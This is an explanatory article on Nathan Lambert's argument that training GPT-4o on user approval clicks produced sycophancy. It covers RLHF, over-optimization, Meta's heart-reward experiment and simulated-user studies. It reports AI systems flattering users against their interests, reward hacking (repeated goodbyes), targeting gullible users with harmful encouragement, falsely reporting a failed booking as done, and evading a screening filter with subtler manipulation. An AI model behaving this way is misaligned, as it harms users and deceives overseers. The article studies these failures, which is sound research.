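# Nathan Lambert's critique of training chatbots on user approval signals

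## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025, and was the flattery intended?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users. OpenAI said one likely cause was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that people leave under ChatGPT's answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that these clicks are too easy for a model to optimize for during training, and that OpenAI shipped the update because it had no test that could detect the damage. He does not want companies to ignore what users think of their products. He considers the flattery a mistake, though many people believe it was intended.

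Lambert has done this kind of training himself. After a doctorate at Berkeley, he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, in May 2022. A blog post he wrote there on training from human feedback went viral after ChatGPT came out, as he recounts in *Farewell Ai2* on Interconnects. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. There he built RewardBench, by his account the first evaluation of reward models, and led post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, for the openly published Olmo models. He left in 2026 and now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on advanced AI, according to the About page of Interconnects. He also discloses there that he has been a paid adviser to Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data, since June 2026. This is relevant to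 his arguments about paid raters, though the arrangement began about a year after his posts on GPT-4o. None of these jobs was at OpenAI, so he infers what he writes about its training from the company's own statements and from talking to people at the labs.

### RLHF, reward models and sycophancy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that score well on a learned estimate of what people prefer. A lab starts with a base model that has learned to continue text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates each response, and an algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The scores are called reward signals, and one training run usually combines several. OpenAI's post-mortem on its April update,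 *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists what the company tries to reward: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the trained model behaves.

People can't read every response a model writes during such a run, so a lab usually trains a second model, the reward model, to do much of the scoring. In the standard setup, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score the chosen response above the rejected one. If the responses score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%. The lab then trains the language model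 to score well on this estimate of people's preferences, errors included.

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Fortune (2025) quoted a Stanford paper's description of models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". Praise is the most visible form, but OpenAI wrote that its April update also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, so the company treated the sycophancy as a safety problem as well as an embarrassment.

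### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Screenshots soon circulated. In one that Fortune described, a person told GPT-4o they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied that this was "incredibly powerful" and that they were "stepping into something very big".

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

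The March version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing the April update, was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that staff called the March version GG and the April update HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI still returned to GG because reverting any further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding.

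### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI first explained the problem that same week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In its post-mortem of 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's store of facts about a user and their past chats) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" once combined. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, since it can favor agreeable answers. Memory made the effect worse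 in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

These hedges matter because Lambert builds his argument on the statements they qualify. The post-mortem doesn't report an experiment in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and measured the effect on flattery. The Times's account is firmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams who reviewed what went into HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That supports the general diagnosis, but it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other signs of liking OpenAI collects.

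It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs feedback was. In its first post, OpenAI said it already used this feedback to teach its models, but in the second it called the reward signal based on it an addition. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, took the second post to mean that OpenAI had never before used ChatGPT's thumbs data in reinforcement learning. The two statements could both be true if the feedback had earlier entered training another way, such as through the choice of fine-tuning examples, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in either post.

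OpenAI was more definite about its failure to catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets run before release, generally looked good, including those on behavior. So did the A/B tests, in which a small group of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users'. Some of the experts who try each model by hand, a step the company calls a vibe check, said that the behavior "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and OpenAI researchers were already working on related questions such as emotional reliance. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It has since called this "the wrong call" and promised to let behavior problems block a launch.

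OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI acknowledged.

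### Lambert's view of the motive

Lambert first responded in late April, before the post-mortem, in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, where he mostly complained about documentation. OpenAI had launched the update on a Friday with a few lines of release notes, which mentioned "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds and an improved ability to guide conversations. Because OpenAI showed no benchmark results, Lambert reasoned that general capabilities had probably not changed much and that internal measures such as user retention (the share of users who keep coming back) had improved notably. He concluded that ChatGPT as a product was now OpenAI's top priority and that the company was giving transparency and safety less priority in favor of growth. He had no retention figures when he wrote this, but the Times's reporting seven months later supported his guess.

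In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, published on 4 May, Lambert (2025) attributed the flattery to a simple error of training and evaluation rather than malice. He wrote that a surprising number of respected people in his circles believed OpenAI had made the change on purpose and retreated only because of the reaction. In his view, OpenAI had taken a risk by training directly on user data without enough controls, and had made its training more complicated faster than it had built tests to match.

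Lambert ruled out a deliberate plan to flatter users for two reasons. First, he thought OpenAI's staff, despite the company's oddities, cared more about giving users useful output than about capturing their attention, even at some cost to the business. Second, he had spoken with people who lead behavior training at several labs. He granted that there was pressure to raise retention, but said it "isn't remotely on their radar". They worry about more immediate problems, such as making a model neither too strict nor too lax on sensitive topics. He did criticize labs for rarely seeing their product as an average user does. They tune a single default model for an enormous range of people, while their own staff use carefully written prompts or special versions.

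Conversations with unnamed colleagues are weak evidence, and those colleagues have a reason to think well of their own work. The conversations are also evidence only about trainers. Lambert acknowledged in the same post that long sessions cost OpenAI money, but that wide use is ChatGPT's biggest advantage and the company has to protect it against rivals such as Character.AI and Meta. The rest of the post, starting with its predictions, is available only to paying subscribers.

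Later in May he was less sure. In *The AI Attention War*, an interview with ChinaTalk podcast host Jordan Schneider, Lambert repeated the technical diagnosis but said that people should eventually examine whether the episode was "somewhat intentional". He described Altman as focused on hypergrowth. But he pointed out that Altman does not edit training data. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior, had done that kind of detailed shaping for years and could delete a phrase she did not want the model to use. Reinforcement learning makes such fine control harder. Lambert also suspected that many researchers at these labs underestimate how far skilled leaders can steer them by setting the story the company tells about itself. He said it was "really unclear" who makes the final decision on a model's behavior and what options they have in front of them.

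By the end of the month, Lambert still thought nobody had planned the flattery, but he was no longer confident that OpenAI's leaders had no part in the pressure behind it.

### Do the incentives matter more than the intent?

Schneider agreed with Lambert that the flattery "clearly wasn't intentional", "at least not on that day", but he worried about what would come later. He said that engineers' power doesn't last, and that the more money is at stake in a technology, the less its makers can decide what it becomes. He was thinking of OpenAI's hiring of Fidji Simo, a former Facebook executive, to run its applications. He expected the retention tactics of social media to reach chatbots whether or not OpenAI wanted them, because some competitor would use them.

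Goedecke, a software engineer, argued more sharply that a chatbot whose constant praise keeps people talking is a dark pattern, a design that tricks people into doing what they would rather not do, like a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. He said this holds even if nobody intended it, because a customer who cannot find a working "unsubscribe" button does not care whether the company broke it on purpose. In a later note he called sycophancy "largely deliberate", meant to improve retention and scores on benchmarks, by which he meant public arenas where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. His best evidence that it was deliberate is a tweet by Mikhail Parakhin, whom he calls an AI insider. Parakhin wrote that when his team first let users read the profiles that a chatbot's memory kept on them, people were so offended by entries like "Has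 narcissistic tendencies" that the team hid the profiles. He gave this as the reason for the burst of sycophantic training. If that is accurate, somebody did choose flattery, though more to avoid insulting people than to hook them. However, this is a single tweet, and OpenAI's post-mortem contains nothing like it.

Goedecke also doubted that the backlash meant much, because the people complaining on Twitter were mostly developers who found the flattery clumsy, and he thought it plausible that the average user enjoyed it. Later events partly supported him. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, and so many users objected to the colder tone that Altman brought the old model back for paying subscribers, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted that December in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend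 It Off*. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were still protesting when OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for GPT-4o's final retirement, although by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it on a given day.

The best evidence on retention comes from the Times, where Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for the product team. Engineers had produced many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. HH stood out in the A/B tests that followed. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. The article establishes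 that return visits counted in favor of HH, but not that anyone at OpenAI asked for a flattering model or that the return figures alone determined which version was chosen.

This conflicts less with what Lambert heard than it might seem to, because his contacts train behavior, while the Times's sources were describing how the company chooses among finished candidates. Trainers may never look at retention even though the people who choose the release do. A company that builds several versions and releases the one users return to most is selecting for whatever brings them back, including flattery, even if nobody there wants flattery. I think Lambert is right that the evidence shows no malice. But the remark about trainers' radar is weaker evidence than he took it to be, because the return figures came in after the trainers had done their part.

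The Journal's reporting suggests that "simple error" needs qualification. People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI had trained it heavily on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day, and that this produced a "wow" bump in daily active users. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but the engineers continued because the results with users were so good. Continuing was still a mistake if the team did not want the outcome, but ignoring a warning is less innocent than failing to test for the problem. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

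Lambert had remarked to Schneider that regulation takes "crises and lawsuits". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. They allege that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency, and they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence. In June, a coalition of 42 attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Internal records of who saw the return figures for HH, and what they made of them before the launch, would be better evidence of intent than Lambert's conversations or the newspapers' anonymous sources.

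## Why would training on thumbs-up ratings make a chatbot flatter its users?

Lambert suspected that users tend to give a thumbs-up to "engagement bait-y" behavior, most of it subtle. He wrote that he had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up in a chat window, though thumbs-down made sense to him as an act of frustration. He told ChinaTalk that most users rate an answer only when it is particularly broken or exceptional.

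Users rarely rate a chatbot's answers. Developers who used a programming assistant called Cider Chat rated about 200 of 36,000 turns over nine weeks, or 0.6%, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Written praise is also rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) puts positive feedback at 1.25% of users' messages and explains that people often leave once they are satisfied. Someone who gets a correct, dull answer will therefore usually not rate it.

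It is harder to show that the few users who do click reward flattery. The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality drew a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those that could distort moral judgments and those that could distort actions. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, sycophantic validation was the most common way to distort someone's picture of reality.

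Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral verdicts in ways that went against their own values, and these users often voiced regret. Ratings can only reflect harm that users have noticed. Sharma and colleagues caution that each rating covers a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

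### From clicks to a reward model

Lambert inferred that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the click. OpenAI has not published the design, so this step is his reconstruction. A click belongs to a single response and not to a pair, so the natural choice is a model that gives response *y* in conversation *x* a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability:

P(up | x, y) = σ(s(x, y)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x, y)))

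This is the formula for paired responses, with a single response's score in place of the difference between two responses' scores. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log P(up) for a thumbs-up and −log(1 − P(up)) for a thumbs-down. If the model predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 for a thumbs-up and 2.3 for a thumbs-down, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections. Lambert called such a reward model unusual but saw no reason why it couldn't work.

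Rating single responses instead of comparing two answers to the same prompt gives up a controlled comparison, because ratings from different conversations also reflect differences in the user, the topic and everything said before. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on accuracy in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta. They took a public set of paired comparisons, randomly removed one response from each pair, and labeled the other good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

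So the format is probably not the main weakness. But the labels in this experiment came from people who had compared two answers, so it doesn't test what happens when the labels come from users who chose to click. If a lab trains only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the data leaves out the majority of users, who don't click, and the score estimates what pleases the people who do.

### Does training always favor the easiest reward?

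OpenAI used the thumbs score alongside several others. Lambert's boldest claim is that, given multiple rewards, reinforcement learning "will always hillclimb on the simplest one", meaning it will make repeated small changes that raise that score. He thought a model as capable as GPT-4o could raise the thumbs score very easily. In a 2026 lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, he repeats the claim but calls it "my intuition", which is a fairer description because he cites no experiment for it.

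A small calculation shows what would have to be true. Labs usually penalize a model for drifting away from its behavior before training. They measure the drift as KL divergence, a kind of distance between the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best that training can do has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + w · r₂(x, y)) / β)

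Here π₀ is the probability of a response before training, π is the probability after it, r₁ is the primary reward, r₂ is the thumbs reward and *w* is the weight on the thumbs reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model can give either a candid reply or a flattering one, and flatters 10% of the time before training. The primary reward is 1 point higher for the candid reply, the thumbs reward is 2 points higher for the flattering one, and β is 0.5. The odds of flattery after training are then (0.1 / 0.9) · e^((2w − 1) / 0.5).

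| Weight on thumbs reward (*w*) | Net advantage of flattery (2*w* − 1) | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | +1 | 45% |

When the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.25, the model flatters less than it did before training, even though that reward favors flattery twice as strongly as the primary reward favors candor. Flattery grows only when the weight exceeds 0.5, because the weighted thumbs reward then favors flattery more strongly than the primary reward favors candor. Adding a thumbs reward therefore doesn't always increase flattery. The strength of the penalty, β, affects how far the model moves but not the direction. Halving β raises flattery from 45% to 86% at a weight of 1 but changes nothing at a weight of 0.5.

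The same arithmetic shows how flattery could spread without a heavy weight on thumbs. OpenAI believed its changes had made the primary reward less effective at restraining sycophancy. If the primary reward in the example scored the two replies equally, a thumbs weight of only 0.25 would bring flattery to 23%. A primary reward could plausibly be this neutral. Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite bad advice. Choosing from more responses barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The prompts were synthetic, though, and the reward model was Anthropic's, not OpenAI's.

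The formula describes where training ends up if it runs to completion, and it has no term for how easy a reward is to raise. Ease does matter during training, and an experiment supports Lambert's intuition about this. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on competition math with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The smallest model reached a full score on length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, so the model raised the easy reward first but could still raise the hard one afterward.

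Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the imbalance by changing the reward weights. For the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With their own training algorithm, this raised accuracy on AIME, a hard math contest, from 53.1% to 57.7%. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that a fixed extra weight on accuracy had limited benefit and that adjusting the weights during training worked better. A lab that adds an easy reward at a seemingly modest weight can therefore badly misjudge its influence. These were math tasks with exact checks, though, and nobody has published the same test with flattery as the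 easy reward.

### Over-optimization and Goodhart's law

The last step in Lambert's argument is that if the thumbs score comes to dominate training, it keeps rising while the answers get worse. The "Over Optimization" chapter of his RLHF textbook distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples, so it does well on them and poorly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model has improved at the task it was given, and its reward rises on new prompts too, but the reward no longer tracks what the lab cares about. Checking the reward on new prompts therefore reveals overfitting, but detecting over-optimization requires a separate measure of quality.

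Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thumbs-up ratings may track quality reasonably well while a company only monitors them, since good answers probably earn more of them when nobody has tuned the answers for approval. Once the company trains on the ratings, training reinforces any feature that raises them, including praise, which is easier to produce than a better answer.

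The classic measurement comes from OpenAI itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than people could affordably supply, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimized a language model against a proxy while tracking both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

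R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy. By this formula the whole gain is gone once *d* reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score and softened the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that nearly the same curve fits methods that skip the separate reward model. It also found that models with little capacity, or little room to move from their starting point, leaned more heavily on simple features such as length.

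Lambert and Gao's team disagree about the KL penalty. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance from the starting model. In the team's experiments, the gold score depended only on that distance, so the penalty gave no benefit over stopping training early. The team warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

Their setup was also an easier case than training on thumbs ratings. The gold model was right by definition, so the only error was the proxy's failure to copy it, and more data could shrink that error. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings could predict every rating perfectly and still train the chatbot to behave badly, because the ratings differ from what is good for the user. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix that, so OpenAI wasn't protected by having more of them than anyone else.

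### Meta's test on live users

Meta's study is the closest public parallel to what OpenAI did, because Han and colleagues trained a chatbot using a reward learned from user clicks and released it to real users. The clicks were hearts, which people can leave on messages from Meta AI. About 0.1% of messages receive one, often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The link was weaker for thumbs-up.

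The reward model learned from a million examples, with every message without a heart counted as a negative. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users clicked the heart, so it predicted clicks very well. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users.

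| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The "bye" column shows reward hacking, which means raising a score through a loophole. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. At a weight of 0.3, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish or just "ok".

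This supports Lambert's main point, since the reward built from clicks was easy to raise and helpfulness suffered. But hearts rose roughly in proportion to the reward's weight, and the researchers saw no obvious hacking at a weight of 0.1, so the easy reward did not simply take over. They trained each reward on its own set of prompts, so their weights are not directly comparable to *w* in the example above. The chatbot also kept ending conversations, which is unlikely to increase engagement. A reward trained on clicks favors whatever accompanies them, which may or may not be flattery. Training on hearts made the chatbot's tone warmer, but the study did not measure sycophancy, so it does not show that the model agreed with users when they were wrong.

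Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the damage but did not eliminate it. For future work, they suggested counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, an approach Liu and colleagues later found effective in math.

### Training on simulated users

Averages like Meta's can hide what happens to particular users. In the formula above, the rewards depend on *x*, the conversation so far, so the balance between candor and flattery can differ between users. If the conversation indicates which users will reward flattery, the strategy that earns the most reward is to flatter them and stay candid with everyone else.

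Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this effect about six months before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had language models play users who rated responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on the rated responses, using KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. The simulated users sought something like therapy, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about a risky choice, or raised political questions.

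Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking task, it learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful answers only to them. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after training on user feedback.

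Two obvious safeguards did little. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini screen out bad conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model replaced its lie with a subtler tactic, talking users out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues built the simulation to bring out these failures. They included hints in the gameable users' background descriptions that these users were gullible or overdependent, although the targeting persisted without the hints. They concede that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, and they ran no test on real people. They argue that it is enough if a small minority of real users give feedback this way. Sharma and colleagues found above-average ratings for Claude's distorting conversations, which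 makes that assumption reasonable but doesn't show that any deployed model has learned to pick out such users.

Ordinary tests might miss a chatbot that had learned to flatter its users. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy model with users of whom 2% were gameable, and it scored no differently from the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

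## Is feedback from paid raters any safer?

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, says that professional raters produce the preference data for the most popular chatbots. Their judgments cost far more than clicks, but a lab can decide what they judge and by what criteria. Comparing responses also removes some of the errors in thumbs ratings, but raters, like users, can still prefer flattering responses.

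### How a lab buys comparisons

A lab usually hires a data vendor to recruit the raters, though some labs employ their own. The lab and vendor agree on written instructions, often long documents that cover corner cases and priorities. Outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert links to a copy he recovered.

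Raters usually mark their preference between two responses on a graded scale. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Before training, labs generally reduce each rating to a label of "chosen" for one response and "rejected" for the other. The chosen response only has to be better than the other, so both can be wrong.

The responses that raters judge should come from the current family of models. Each model has its own writing habits, and Lambert explains that judgments of a closely related model's responses are more reliable where training will change the model most. A small data contract costs about $500,000 and typically delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The lab refines its instructions in the first weeks and discards more of the data from those weeks than from later ones, hoping that the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five.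 Lambert thinks labs probably spend millions of dollars on data that they never use to train a final model.

### What a comparison cancels

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, writes the formula for paired responses as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where *r* is a response's score. The loss for each comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the other response and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both has no effect on it.

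Suppose, using invented numbers, that people value a flattering reply one point more than a candid one on any topic. Suppose also that requests for birthday poems attract thumbs-up, which adds three points to any reply to them, while replies to tax questions lose one point. If a candid reply otherwise scores zero, users who leave ratings behave as follows.

| Prompt | Thumbs-up for candid reply | Thumbs-up for flattering reply | Raters who prefer the flattering reply |
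|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem | 95% | 98% | 73% |
| Tax question | 27% | 50% | 73% |

A candid poem gets much better thumbs ratings than a flattering tax answer purely because of the topic. Comparing two replies to the same prompt removes the effect of the topic, but a flattering reply still has an advantage over a candid one.

A reward model that could perfectly separate the topic's effect on a rating from the reply's would do no harm here, since a chatbot can't choose what people ask. But with one rating per reply, the model can easily attribute the rating to the wrong cause. In Meta's experiment with hearts, users tended to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, and the chatbot learned to say "bye". If raters had compared two replies at the same point in the same chat, the chat's pleasantness would have affected both equally, and "bye" would have been rewarded only if the raters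 preferred it.

The two kinds of data differ in more than format:

| | Curated comparisons | Thumbs clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the judgment | Two or more responses to one prompt | A single response |
| Judge | A recruited rater, who may also have written the prompt | The user who asked |
| Instructions | Written criteria agreed with the vendor | None |
| Missing from the sample | Ordinary users with a real stake in the answer | The great majority, who never click |

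Paid raters are at a disadvantage because they have to guess whether the advice worked, which a user may know. Lambert leaves open whether judgments raters make at work carry over to end users, and whether raters follow the instructions or their own values.

A lab can also collect comparisons without the other features of curation. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI relied heavily on users' choices between paired responses to train GPT-4o. These users were judging responses to their own prompts, without detailed criteria. Switching from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to paired choices is therefore not much of a safeguard by itself.

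### Should the person who asks also judge the answer?

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and co-authored its over-optimization experiments, thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, especially if that person is the user. Lambert quoted this view in his May 2025 post. Schulman also called the issue important and understudied.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people who write a prompt based on a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not hold that belief. They don't test this. They also point out that raters may choose a supportive answer because it feels kinder, even if they know it is wrong. Having someone other than the prompt's writer rate the answers wouldn't prevent that.

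One group can easily write single questions for another to compare the answers to later, but conversations are harder to divide this way. When raters judge every turn, the chat normally continues from the response they chose, so a separate prompt writer would have to wait for each decision before writing the next message. Lambert concludes that multi-turn collection is "not really practical" if the prompt's author can't also label. A lab that insisted on separate people would have little data from long conversations, which give a chatbot the most evidence of what its user wants to hear.

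The available evidence on Schulman's idea is indirect. For the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each response in three public datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

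| Dataset | People choosing | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users voting on answers to their own prompts | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The last column fits Schulman's idea. When a moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, real users strongly favored agreement, while the crowdworkers, who had less at stake in the conversation, favored it only slightly. Across all claims, though, the crowdworkers favored agreement a little more than the real users did.

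The datasets also differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, describes a mix of prompts, some written by annotators and others supplied by the researchers. The researchers also asked a model for responses that represented diverse values, which may explain why 70% of the comparisons were ties on agreeableness. Comparing the self-written and supplied prompts within that dataset would be a cleaner test.

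### How much do raters reward agreement?

Researchers knew before the GPT-4o update that curated comparisons can favor sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model that used these features to correctly predict 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices on new pairs. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped.

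In a second experiment, the same team wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They paired a persuasive answer that agreed with the user with a truthful one. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on human comparisons, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

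Sharma, Tong and colleagues then showed each pair of answers, one sycophantic and one an explained correction, to five crowdworkers who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. So even independent raters sometimes reward sycophancy, because they can't always tell which answer is right. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each sycophantic answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

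The more recent grading by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes the crowdworkers' preference for agreement look less damning, because users are often right and a good answer then agrees with them. On valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, well above the averages for those datasets. The researchers acknowledge that a reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right, but they did not train a model to test this.

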